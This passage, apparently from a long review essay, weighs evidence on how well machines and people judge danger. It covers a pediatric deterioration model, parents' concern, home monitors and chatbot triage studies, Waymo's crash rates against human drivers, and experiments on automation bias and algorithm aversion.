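P-WIN also depends on the judgement of the clinicians it seems to outperform. Of its 550 inputs, 335 concern medication staff had given and 110 concern laboratory results. A doctor who is uneasy about a child may order a blood test or start a drug, and the model can detect that unease from the record. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the model mainly reflects the children's physical condition because its most important inputs are mostly vital signs. Most of the emergencies were also treatments clinicians chose to give, so P-WIN may partly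 be predicting what staff will do from signs that they are already worried.

For these reasons, the gap of 50 percentage points is a poor measure of how much better the machine is than a good clinician. Tweedy and colleagues call the huddle only the best available proxy for human performance. Their results are stronger evidence that a hospital relying on two meetings a day will miss emergencies that a continuous check of its records could catch.

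The advantage was smaller for cardiac arrest. P-WIN warned of eight of the ten arrests that required resuscitation, and the huddle warned of five. The huddle or the rule-based tool caught the two that P-WIN missed, so the three together warned of all ten. This supports letting people raise alarms in addition to the machine's, though ten cases are very few.

P-WIN did worst with recent arrivals. The emergencies it missed happened a median of 25 hours after admission, compared with 151 hours for those it caught. Newly admitted children have short records, so clinicians have the most to contribute at that stage. The result may not transfer to other hospitals, since the researchers built and tested the model in the same unit. A version with only 12 facts caught 69 percent of the emergencies, which resembles Dawes's finding that simple formulas often do nearly as well as elaborate ones.

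### Whether parents' concern adds to a model

Parental concern is not a listed input of the 2025 sepsis models or P-WIN, so the best evidence on whether adding it would improve a model's predictions comes from much simpler models.

In the Australian sepsis study, adding parents' concern to the six facts raised the AUROC for sepsis on arrival only from 0.75 to 0.76, but it raised the AUROC for bacterial infection by 0.063. Parents' concern was still associated with bacterial infection after Sever and colleagues adjusted for the six facts, while nurses' and doctors' concern was not. The parents may have noticed something the professionals had missed. But this was the only one of several outcomes for which parents' concern improved the model's predictions, and the margin of error ran from 0.004 to 0.122, so the improvement could be very small or due to chance.

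The findings of Mills and colleagues are more encouraging, because a parent who notices a change seven hours before the monitor detects it has information missing from the vital signs. A model that combines hundreds of facts might still detect the deterioration before the parent or the monitor. To find out, a hospital would have to record parents' answers, add them to such a model and test it on new patients.

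A rough calculation shows how a parent's concern might be weighed in the meantime. Suppose the sepsis model gives an all-clear, which leaves about a 1 in 2,200 chance of sepsis, and the parent then says the child is getting worse. Such reports were about three and a half times as common among the Australian children who went to intensive care as among the others. If they were equally informative about sepsis, and independent of the model, the chance would rise to about 1 in 600. Examining the child again would then be worthwhile if missing sepsis is more than about 600 times as harmful as an unnecessary examination, which seems reasonable for a life-threatening illness.

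A calm parent is a much weaker reason to dismiss an alert. After an alert, the chance of sepsis is about 1 in 59. If the parent isn't worried, it would fall to about 1 in 67 based on the Australian figures, or about 1 in 110 based on the Finnish ones. Both are well above the 1 in 600 that justified a second examination.

### Machines at home

At home, no nurse measures the child's blood pressure, and most sick children are not seriously ill. A tool used there needs high specificity to avoid sending most families to hospital unnecessarily. Pöyry and colleagues cite a trial in which parents of 294 children with flu-like symptoms used a web-based tool to decide whether they needed emergency care. The tool's sensitivity was 93 percent and its specificity 13 percent, almost the same as those of parental worry in the Finnish study. Parents who followed it would have done about as well by going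 to hospital whenever they felt worried.

A smartphone app called Should I See a Doctor did better in a test with 126 parents, reaching a sensitivity of 84 percent and a specificity of 74 percent. But the researchers compared the app with a triage nurse's advice, not with how ill the children turned out to be, so if the app was right and the nurse wrong, they counted it as the app's mistake.

Infant oxygen monitors measure blood oxygen, which parents can't reliably judge by sight. *Accuracy of Pulse Oximetry-Based Home Baby Monitors* (Bonafide et al., 2018) compared two consumer devices with a hospital monitor on 30 infants in hospital. The Owlet Smart Sock 2 had a sensitivity of 88.8 percent and a specificity of 85.7 percent for low oxygen. The other device, Baby Vida, never detected low oxygen. Owlet has since changed its products, and the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a newer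 one in 2023, so these figures can't be assumed to apply to current models.

Even an accurate monitor might not make a baby safer. The American Academy of Pediatrics advised in 2022 against using home monitors to reduce the risk of sudden infant death, because there was no good evidence that they do. It was also concerned that parents with a monitor might become less careful about safe sleep. This is the problem of reliance described earlier for alarms. A parent who puts a baby to sleep on its front, trusting the monitor to sound if anything goes wrong, has replaced an effective precaution with an uncertain warning.

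Chatbots need no equipment and will discuss any symptom, but recent tests of how well they judge urgency are discouraging. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked what was wrong and where to seek help. Some participants used one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home. When the chatbots were given the scenarios directly, they identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases but chose the right level of care in only about 56 percent. People using the chatbots chose the right level in fewer than 45 percent of cases, no better than the control group.

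Both the participants and the chatbots contributed to the low score for people using chatbots. Participants left out important details and did not always pick the right suggestion from those the chatbot offered. A panicking parent could easily do the same. The study used chatbots from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but their scores on written cases would not show whether parents get better advice from them.

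In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent product, OpenAI's health service, on cases written by clinicians. It recommended too low a level of care in more than half of the cases that doctors considered emergencies. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but did worse when the danger was less obvious. In borderline cases, it was more likely to recommend less urgent care if a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. So a parent who tells a chatbot that the child's grandmother thinks it is only a cold may get a more reassuring answer about the same symptoms.

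None of these tests compared parents' and chatbots' judgements of real sick children at home. On this evidence, a chatbot's reassurance is little reason for a parent to stay at home if they think their child may be seriously ill. Parents have more reason to follow a recommendation to seek emergency care, because if it is wrong, they usually lose only an evening in a waiting room.

### Moral disapproval and estimates of danger

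People's judgements of danger to children also depend on things that don't affect the danger. Thomas, Stanford and Sarnecka (2016), in *No Child Left Alone*, asked participants to rate the danger to a child whose parent had left them alone for a short time. The child's situation was the same in each version of a story, but in one version an accident kept the parent away, and in the others the parent had left to work, volunteer, relax or meet a lover.

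Participants rated the child as in more danger when the parent had left on purpose than when the absence was accidental, and they gave the highest ratings when the parent was meeting a lover. If anything, a planned absence should be safer, because the parent can prepare for it. The participants seem to have judged the parent's conduct first and let that judgement raise their estimate of the risk.

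The participants in the study were strangers reading stories, so the results are little help in judging how accurately parents assess their own children's illnesses. They are more relevant to people who assess other families, including those who report possible neglect to child-protection agencies. A model that never receives the reason for a parent's absence can't respond to it directly. But if engineers train the model on people's ratings of danger, or on records of which families people chose to report, it may learn to treat disapproval as evidence of risk.

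## Crash records of driverless cars and human drivers

Crash records, unlike ratings of danger, do not depend on whether anyone disapproves of the driver. They are still a cruder measure of hazard judgement in other ways. A crash can result from slow reactions as well as from misjudging a danger, and a needless stop for a plastic bag is not recorded unless somebody hits the car. But driverless cars have now covered hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, far more than any experiment could. Nearly all the usable evidence concerns Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

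### Making the comparison fair

The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports 69 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025. The increase looks less alarming given the growth in driving, as Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 5 million miles in Los Angeles by the end of 2024 and 67 million by June 2026. Comparing them with human drivers requires a rate, such as crashes per million miles, and several things can distort it.

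A fair comparison of driverless cars and human drivers has to count the same kinds of crash for both. Since 2021, NHTSA has ordered companies to report crashes involving automated cars, and until June 2025 the order covered almost any physical contact. One report describes a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or does a certain amount of damage, which is $1,000 in California and Texas.

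About half of all crashes involving human drivers, and about a third of those that cause injury, are never reported to the police. Researchers can correct for this by excluding driverless cars' minor crashes or by adding an estimate of the missing human ones. If 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, police records contain only 68 of every 100, so researchers have to raise the recorded human rate by 47 percent.

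A fair comparison also needs data from similar roads. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including freeway driving in the human crash rate would make a driverless taxi that keeps to city streets look worse than it is. Crash rates vary between districts of the same city too.

To compare robotaxis with human drivers fairly, researchers have to count crashed vehicles rather than collisions. Waymo illustrates this with two people who each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one collision in 200 miles, but each of them crashed after 100. A robotaxi that hits another car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of them, but it would look twice as bad if compared with their one collision per 200 miles. For the United States in 2022, the two methods give 1.9 collisions and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

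### The insurance institute's study

The main independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research organisation funded by car insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) analysed the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint submitted to a journal.

The 1,692 reports they started with described only 977 incidents, because companies filed updates and contractors filed duplicates. They then removed incidents on private property, incidents in which a person was driving, and events that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. That left 736 incidents. For each one, they read the company's narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no well-known name on its side. The answer was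 yes or maybe for 159 incidents (22 percent), 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

The human figures came from police records and official mileage for the same urban areas, excluding freeways. They covered about 900,000 crash involvements over 222 billion miles.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
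|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Allowing for the margin of error, the overall reduction is between 60 and 75 percent. Waymo's cars also had 81 percent fewer crashes that injured someone. The Austin result is based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance, so the result is hardly evidence either way.

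The smaller gap in San Francisco may come from comparing different areas. Waymo drove mainly in the city, while the human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting might explain the smaller gap instead.

Some kinds of crash were too rare to support a conclusion. Waymo's cars had three collisions with cyclists, so their true rate could be well below the human one or well above it. But they ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, a large enough difference to be convincing even with only two such crashes.

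### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in the same four cities and Atlanta. The company calculates that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 183 instead of 1,024), and 95 percent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone (about three instead of 58).

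Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied it to the first 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. They found the largest reduction at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes between vehicles was 96 percent lower than the human benchmark.

| | IIHS | Waymo |
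|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50.0 million | 271.3 million |
| Period | July 2021 to December 2024 | Up to June 2026 |
| Waymo injury crashes counted | Those a reasonable person would report to police | All those in the federal reports with an alleged injury |
| Unreported human crashes | No adjustment | Assumes 32% of injury crashes are missing |
| Human driving used | Whole urban areas | Weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives |
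| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Difference | 81% lower | 82% lower |

Waymo's total includes the institute's 50 million miles, so adding the two totals would count those miles twice. The two studies also share their main sources, the crash reports Waymo files and the mileage it chooses to publish. The close agreement between 81 and 82 percent is partly luck. The percentages are similar despite different underlying counts because both of Waymo's rates are about two and a half times the institute's.

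Waymo's result depends heavily on its estimate of the human injury-crash rate in San Francisco. The company puts that rate at 6.71 per million miles, while the institute puts it at 1.27. San Francisco accounts for 30 percent of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes the company estimates human drivers would have had. Using the institute's San Francisco figure, raised by 47 percent for unreported crashes, would lower the overall reduction from 82 to about 71 percent. Waymo's higher figure is probably closer to the truth for the dense streets its cars use.

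### How far the result could be wrong

Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the classification would have to be very wrong to erase the 68 percent reduction the institute found. Human drivers would have had about 203 crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 Waymo crashes and dismissed another 308 as too minor. Waymo's count would reach 203 only if they had wrongly dismissed 139 of those 308, or 45 percent.

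They also checked the federal data for police involvement, which appeared in 68 percent of the incidents they had judged reportable and 16 percent of those they had dismissed. If 16 percent of Waymo's dismissed incidents belonged in the count, its crash rate would still be about 44 percent below the human rate. However, the companies write the narratives, so a company that described its crashes mildly would tend to get a better score. Airbag deployments are harder to understate, and by Waymo's count its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle.

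Differences in road speed are a more serious problem for the comparison. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human crashes. None of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit above 45, where human drivers had at least a fifth of theirs. Crashes at low speed injure fewer people, so some of the reduction in injuries probably reflects where the cars drove. Estimating how much would require knowing how many miles Waymo's cars and the human drivers each drove at each speed limit.

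The same gap in the data makes it hard to interpret another finding, which TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) calls unexpected. Waymo had 41 percent of its crashes in the dark, compared with 27 percent for human drivers, although its radar and laser sensors don't need daylight. The sensors may work less well in the dark than the company hopes, or the taxis may do a larger share of their driving at night than human drivers do.

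Waymo's injury figures are also lower partly because about half of its cars that crashed had nobody inside to be hurt. If the empty cars had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones did, the 81 percent reduction in the institute's study would be nearer 74 percent. Comparisons by journey instead of by mile also need to account for empty trips, because a robotaxi has to reach its passenger first. If half of its miles were empty, its crash rate per mile with a passenger would be double the published rate, or about 2.6 per million, which is still below the human rate of 4.06.

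Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics argue the comparison shows little more than the value of automatic emergency braking, because Waymo's cars are new and have expensive sensors while the human-driven fleet is ageing. An insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering about 25 million miles, partly answers this objection. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 percent fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's biggest advantage is at intersections, whereas emergency braking mainly prevents a car from running into the one ahead.

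Waymo's crash record also reflects some human help. Its cars can request information from a remote human agent when they encounter something difficult or unusual, like the systems described earlier that learn when to defer to a person. The federal crash reports do not record the crashes that an agent's answer prevented.

Neither study covers freeway driving. CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reports that California has since banned Waymo's taxis from freeways after a string of incidents, and that the company has suspended freeway driving everywhere.

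The data cover floods almost as poorly. Only two of the 64 Waymo crashes happened on a wet road, and wet roads were also a small part of the human record in the same cities, so these numbers provide very little evidence of how well the car judges deep water. Crash counts also leave out the harm from a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance or passes a stopped school bus, both of which Streetsblog USA mentions. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety figures can serve as public relations that play down rare situations and embarrassing traffic jams.

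### Comparing the machine with an attentive driver

Both studies use the average human driver as their benchmark. A machine could beat that benchmark largely by never being drunk, tired or distracted. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, points to the same lapses when he says that these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

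Researchers can't directly calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive attentively. But to match Waymo's crash rate in the institute's study, an attentive driver would have to crash 68 percent less often than the average driver.

That is demanding, partly because careful people can't prevent every crash. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, reports that in August 2026 a driver ran into the back of a Waymo car that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver for following too closely. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 crashes, a rate of 0.2 per million miles. When two human drivers collide, one is usually more to blame than the other. If the average driver is the main contributor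 in about half of their crashes, the human rate is about 2 per million miles. An attentive person would therefore have to cause only a tenth as many crashes as the average driver to match the car on this measure, although the judgements about blame again rest on Waymo's narratives.

Waymo also uses a model of a human driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". Engineers can put a simulated car and this simulated driver in the same emergency and see which avoids a collision. In related work, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The second figure is more informative, because replacing a speeding or drunk driver with one who is neither will prevent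 many crashes without any special skill at judging danger.

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board has opened an investigation. Comparing the car with an attentive human driver in a case like this requires assuming how fast the human would have been going.

An invented example shows how much that assumption matters. A child steps out 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 miles an hour. If a computer is driving and starts braking hard after half a second, the car will stop in about 10 metres. A human driver who takes a second to react will hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. But a human driver who had seen the school, expected children and slowed to 15 miles an hour would also stop in about 10 metres, with the same one-second reaction. A simulation that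 starts both drivers at 20 miles an hour compares their reactions but leaves out the earlier judgement that the street was dangerous.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are so rare per mile that a fleet can go a long time without one by luck. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. American drivers at the time had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance that it will drive m miles without a death is e^(−r × m). When r is the human rate, that chance must be no more than 5 percent. This happens when r × m reaches about 3, so m has to be 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would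 need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent takes far longer. It requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance in the first calculation, but they included fatal crashes. The Los Angeles Times describes three involving Waymo cars and says that the company did not appear to be at fault in any of them. One, in San Francisco, involved at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo car. In Arizona in 2025, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car and was thrown into the road. The third happened in Dallas in August 2026. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, police believe that an SUV hit a pedestrian, who fell into the opposite lane, where the Waymo car hit him. Waymo said that its car had detected the man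 and slowed to about 5 miles an hour, and that he struck its left rear.

If a comparison counts human drivers' crashes regardless of blame, it must count Waymo's the same way. In the institute's four cities, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This is higher than 1.09 partly because a crash that kills one person may involve several vehicles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes over the distance of Waymo's first 50 million miles, and would have none about a third of the time. Waymo's lack of fatal crashes to the end of 2024 was therefore weak evidence that it was safer than human drivers.

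Over 271.3 million miles, the same rate would produce about six fatal crashes. If the San Francisco and Arizona crashes were the only ones in that period, Waymo had two. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time. This is encouraging, but it depends heavily on the assumed human crash rate. Waymo's streets are slower than the average for those cities, and if human drivers have only half as many fatal crashes per mile on them, the 6 percent becomes 42 percent. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

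Serious injuries provide earlier evidence because they are much more common than deaths. Waymo's cars had about three crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected for human drivers, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The margin of error for a count of three extends to just under nine, which would still be 85 percent below the human figure. Waymo's count may still rise, because it leaves out cases for which the company has not yet obtained the police report. A low rate of serious injury also doesn't rule out a rare software fault that would kill several people at once, and such a fault might not appear until a fleet had driven hundreds of millions of miles.

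### What other operators' records lack

These rates don't apply to driverless cars in general. Companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for a comparison. Teoh and colleagues found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, 41 of them with no driver in the car. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit. About 35 percent of the Cruise incidents were serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18 percent of Waymo's. Cruise may have had worse crashes or fewer minor ones, and nobody outside the company can tell which without its mileage.

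Zoox, which Amazon owns, had ten police-reportable crashes in the same period, none of them when the car was driverless. Its record up to the end of 2024 therefore reflects cars with a human ready to intervene, whereas it now offers passengers driverless rides.

The Los Angeles Times reports that Tesla runs its robotaxi service in Austin only until 11 p.m., and quotes Elon Musk as saying that the company is working on not running over pets that are hard to see in the dark. The restriction may well be prudent, but it also means that a fair benchmark for Tesla would have to leave out human driving late at night, when crash rates are higher. The official mileage figures that researchers use are not broken down by time of day.

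Crash rates that manufacturers publish for partially automated cars are even harder to use. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* concludes that these rates can't be meaningfully compared with baseline figures unless everyone defines crashes and mileage in the same way. The published rates are also for cars that a human is usually supervising.

Even with full disclosure, small fleets would need time to show how their safety compares with that of human drivers. Electrek put one Waymo competitor's total at 380,000 unsupervised miles in July 2026. At the rate in the institute's study, human drivers would have had about 1.5 police-reported crashes over that distance, so an equally safe fleet would have had about a one-in-five chance of having none.

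## Experiments on people who can accept or reject machine advice

Crash records of driverless cars mostly show how a machine performs when nobody aboard can overrule it. Experiments can compare the human alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same task, because the researcher decides who sees the machine's answer. In most of these experiments, the machine gives advice and a person makes the final decision.

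### Better than the person, worse than the better judge

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues measured these gaps with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means an average score 2.3 points lower. The average g for people with AI was −0.23 against the better judge, with a margin of error from −0.39 to −0.07, and +0.64 against people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a random score from people with AI would beat a random score from the better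 judge about 44 percent of the time, and would beat a random score from an unaided person about 67 percent of the time.

Doctors usually do better with a tool than alone, which is what a hospital needs to know if it has to keep a doctor in charge. A hospital that can choose who decides should also ask whether a doctor with the tool does better than the tool alone. Comparing the combination with whichever of the two did better alone is slightly unfair to the combination, because researchers pick the better one after seeing the results. If the human and the AI are equally good, the one that scored higher by luck is used as the benchmark.

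That bias can't explain the most useful finding, which is that the result depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both where people were the better judges (g = +0.46), but fell short of the AI where the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). All figures below are percentages, and the last column is a calculation of how often at least one judge would be right if their errors were independent.

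| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | 88 |
| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 | 95 |

With birds, participants would have scored 81 percent by always keeping their own answers, and they gained 9 of a possible 14 points above that by selectively accepting the AI's. With hotel reviews, they would have scored 73 percent by always accepting the AI's answers, but they lost 4 points by overriding some of them. Cabrera and colleagues also gave participants misleading information, telling them that the AI was 90 percent accurate although a third of the 30 items came from groups on which it did much worse.

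A person and a machine together can judge danger better than either alone only if the person overrides the machine in the right cases. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own answer. If so, a parent who judges floods less accurately than the car will probably do better with its warnings than without them, but worse than the car would alone.

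Judging hazards usually means choosing among fixed options, and combinations of people and AI did badly on such tasks, with an average of −0.27. Tasks such as writing or drawing showed an average gain of 0.19, which could be due to chance. Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference. Only three experiments divided the task between the human and the AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to support a conclusion. Results varied so much between experiments that the overall average of −0.23 is a poor predictor for any particular car or hospital.

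People's answers can still contain information that the machine lacks. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that collected diagnoses of written cases from people and AI models separately and then combined them. The mixed groups were the most accurate, because people and models made different mistakes. So when giving people machine advice produces a poor result, their own judgement may still have been useful, but they may have used it on the wrong cases.

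### What people could learn from feedback

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and argue that the experiments gave people little chance to improve. The typical study gave participants 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no information about whether their answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions with such feedback.

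Combinations of a person and an AI scored 0.12 above the better of the two when people got feedback and 0.17 below when they didn't, though both figures are compatible with no difference. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. The loss is clear, but the gain comes from only 24 results and its margin of error includes zero. A plausible reason is that an explanation makes a wrong answer more persuasive until people have learned which explanations tend to accompany mistakes.

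No study in the set assigned feedback at random, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. But the finding fits Kahneman and Klein's view that intuition needs feedback to become trustworthy. It also suggests that when a driver obeys a flood warning, a car manufacturer could try having the car report the next day what a river gauge had recorded.

### Trials with newer AI

Most of the AI in the 2024 meta-analysis did not generate text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the loss to 0.20.

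Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone, so the loss is estimated from less than a tenth of them. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, the models it covers are probably well behind those people now use.

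Trials with doctors show a similar gap between how well a model performs alone and how well people perform with its help. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a model released in 2023, had a median score of 76 percent, against 74 percent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

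Doctors benefited more from AI in later trials. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that GPT-4 improved doctors' treatment decisions in a 2025 trial, although the doctors took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors also diagnosed better with AI, whether they saw its opinion before or after giving their own. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

### Rejecting good advice

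Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it is still more accurate than a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey demonstrated it in 2015. In several of their experiments, participants used application data to predict how well business students would do. Some participants first saw an algorithm's forecasts alongside the true results. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's forecasts or on a person's, often their own. Although the algorithm was more accurate on average, those who had seen it make mistakes were less likely to choose it, and they forgave human mistakes more readily.

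In these experiments, participants who had not seen the algorithm err chose it more often than they chose a person. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that other researchers still often cite the experiments as proof that people distrust algorithms in general.

Their own experiments found the opposite of aversion. In one, 202 people guessed a man's or woman's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was almost exactly right. Some participants believed it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

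weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when it came from the algorithm and 0.30 when it came from people. At those weights, someone who first guessed 140 pounds would move to about 150 after hearing from the algorithm and 147 after hearing from people. Participants therefore relied more on the algorithm's advice than on other people's, but they still gave more weight to their own guess, even though the advice was an average of 415 estimates and deserved more weight than any single estimate.

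People's preference for the algorithm weakened when they had to choose between it and their own judgement, which is the choice a driver faces. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living also relied on the algorithm less than ordinary participants did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

Giving people a little control can reduce their aversion to algorithms. In experiments published in 2018, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants adjust an imperfect algorithm's forecasts. This made them much more likely to use the algorithm, which improved their forecasts. The size of the permitted adjustment mattered little, so people seem to have cared more about having some control than about how much they had. Designers would find this hard to apply to a flood warning, because a driver either enters deep water or doesn't. But a car that refuses to take a flooded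 road could still let the driver choose among the dry ones.

### Accepting bad advice

Automation bias means following a machine's output without adequate checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had written the suggestions. They made the first 10 correct to build the radiologists' confidence, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

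| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls overstate the harm of bad advice compared with no advice, because good advice had probably raised the figures in the middle column. The suggestions were right in 28 of the 40 later cases, or 70 percent. If the rates in the table apply to those cases, the least experienced radiologists were right about 62 percent of the time and the most experienced about 71 percent. The least experienced group accepted wrong suggestions but also rejected about a fifth of the correct ones, so they would have scored higher by copying every suggestion.

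Other experiments found much smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in a sample, then showed them an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, the experts moved to the AI's side of a critical 25 percent threshold only 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 abandoned a correct judgement. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The experts had committed to an estimate before seeing the AI's, which may have protected them.

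People also follow bad advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the medical advice but the researchers labelled some of it as AI output. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. Some apparent automation bias may therefore be a general difficulty in ignoring a confident suggestion.

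Evidence from working clinics is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment and others did not. Researchers could not reliably tell the two groups' notes apart, and found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot. But the result doesn't show how they would have handled a dangerous mistake, and we would also expect it if they had ignored good advice.

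### Why one error appears and not the other

The same group of people can both follow incorrect advice and reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets did not necessarily have better judgement, since someone who ignores all advice will never follow incorrect advice.

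Experience also helps or hurts depending on how good the machine is. It protected the radiologists when the machine was wrong but made the security professionals less accurate when the algorithm was right, because in both cases experienced people relied more on their own judgement.

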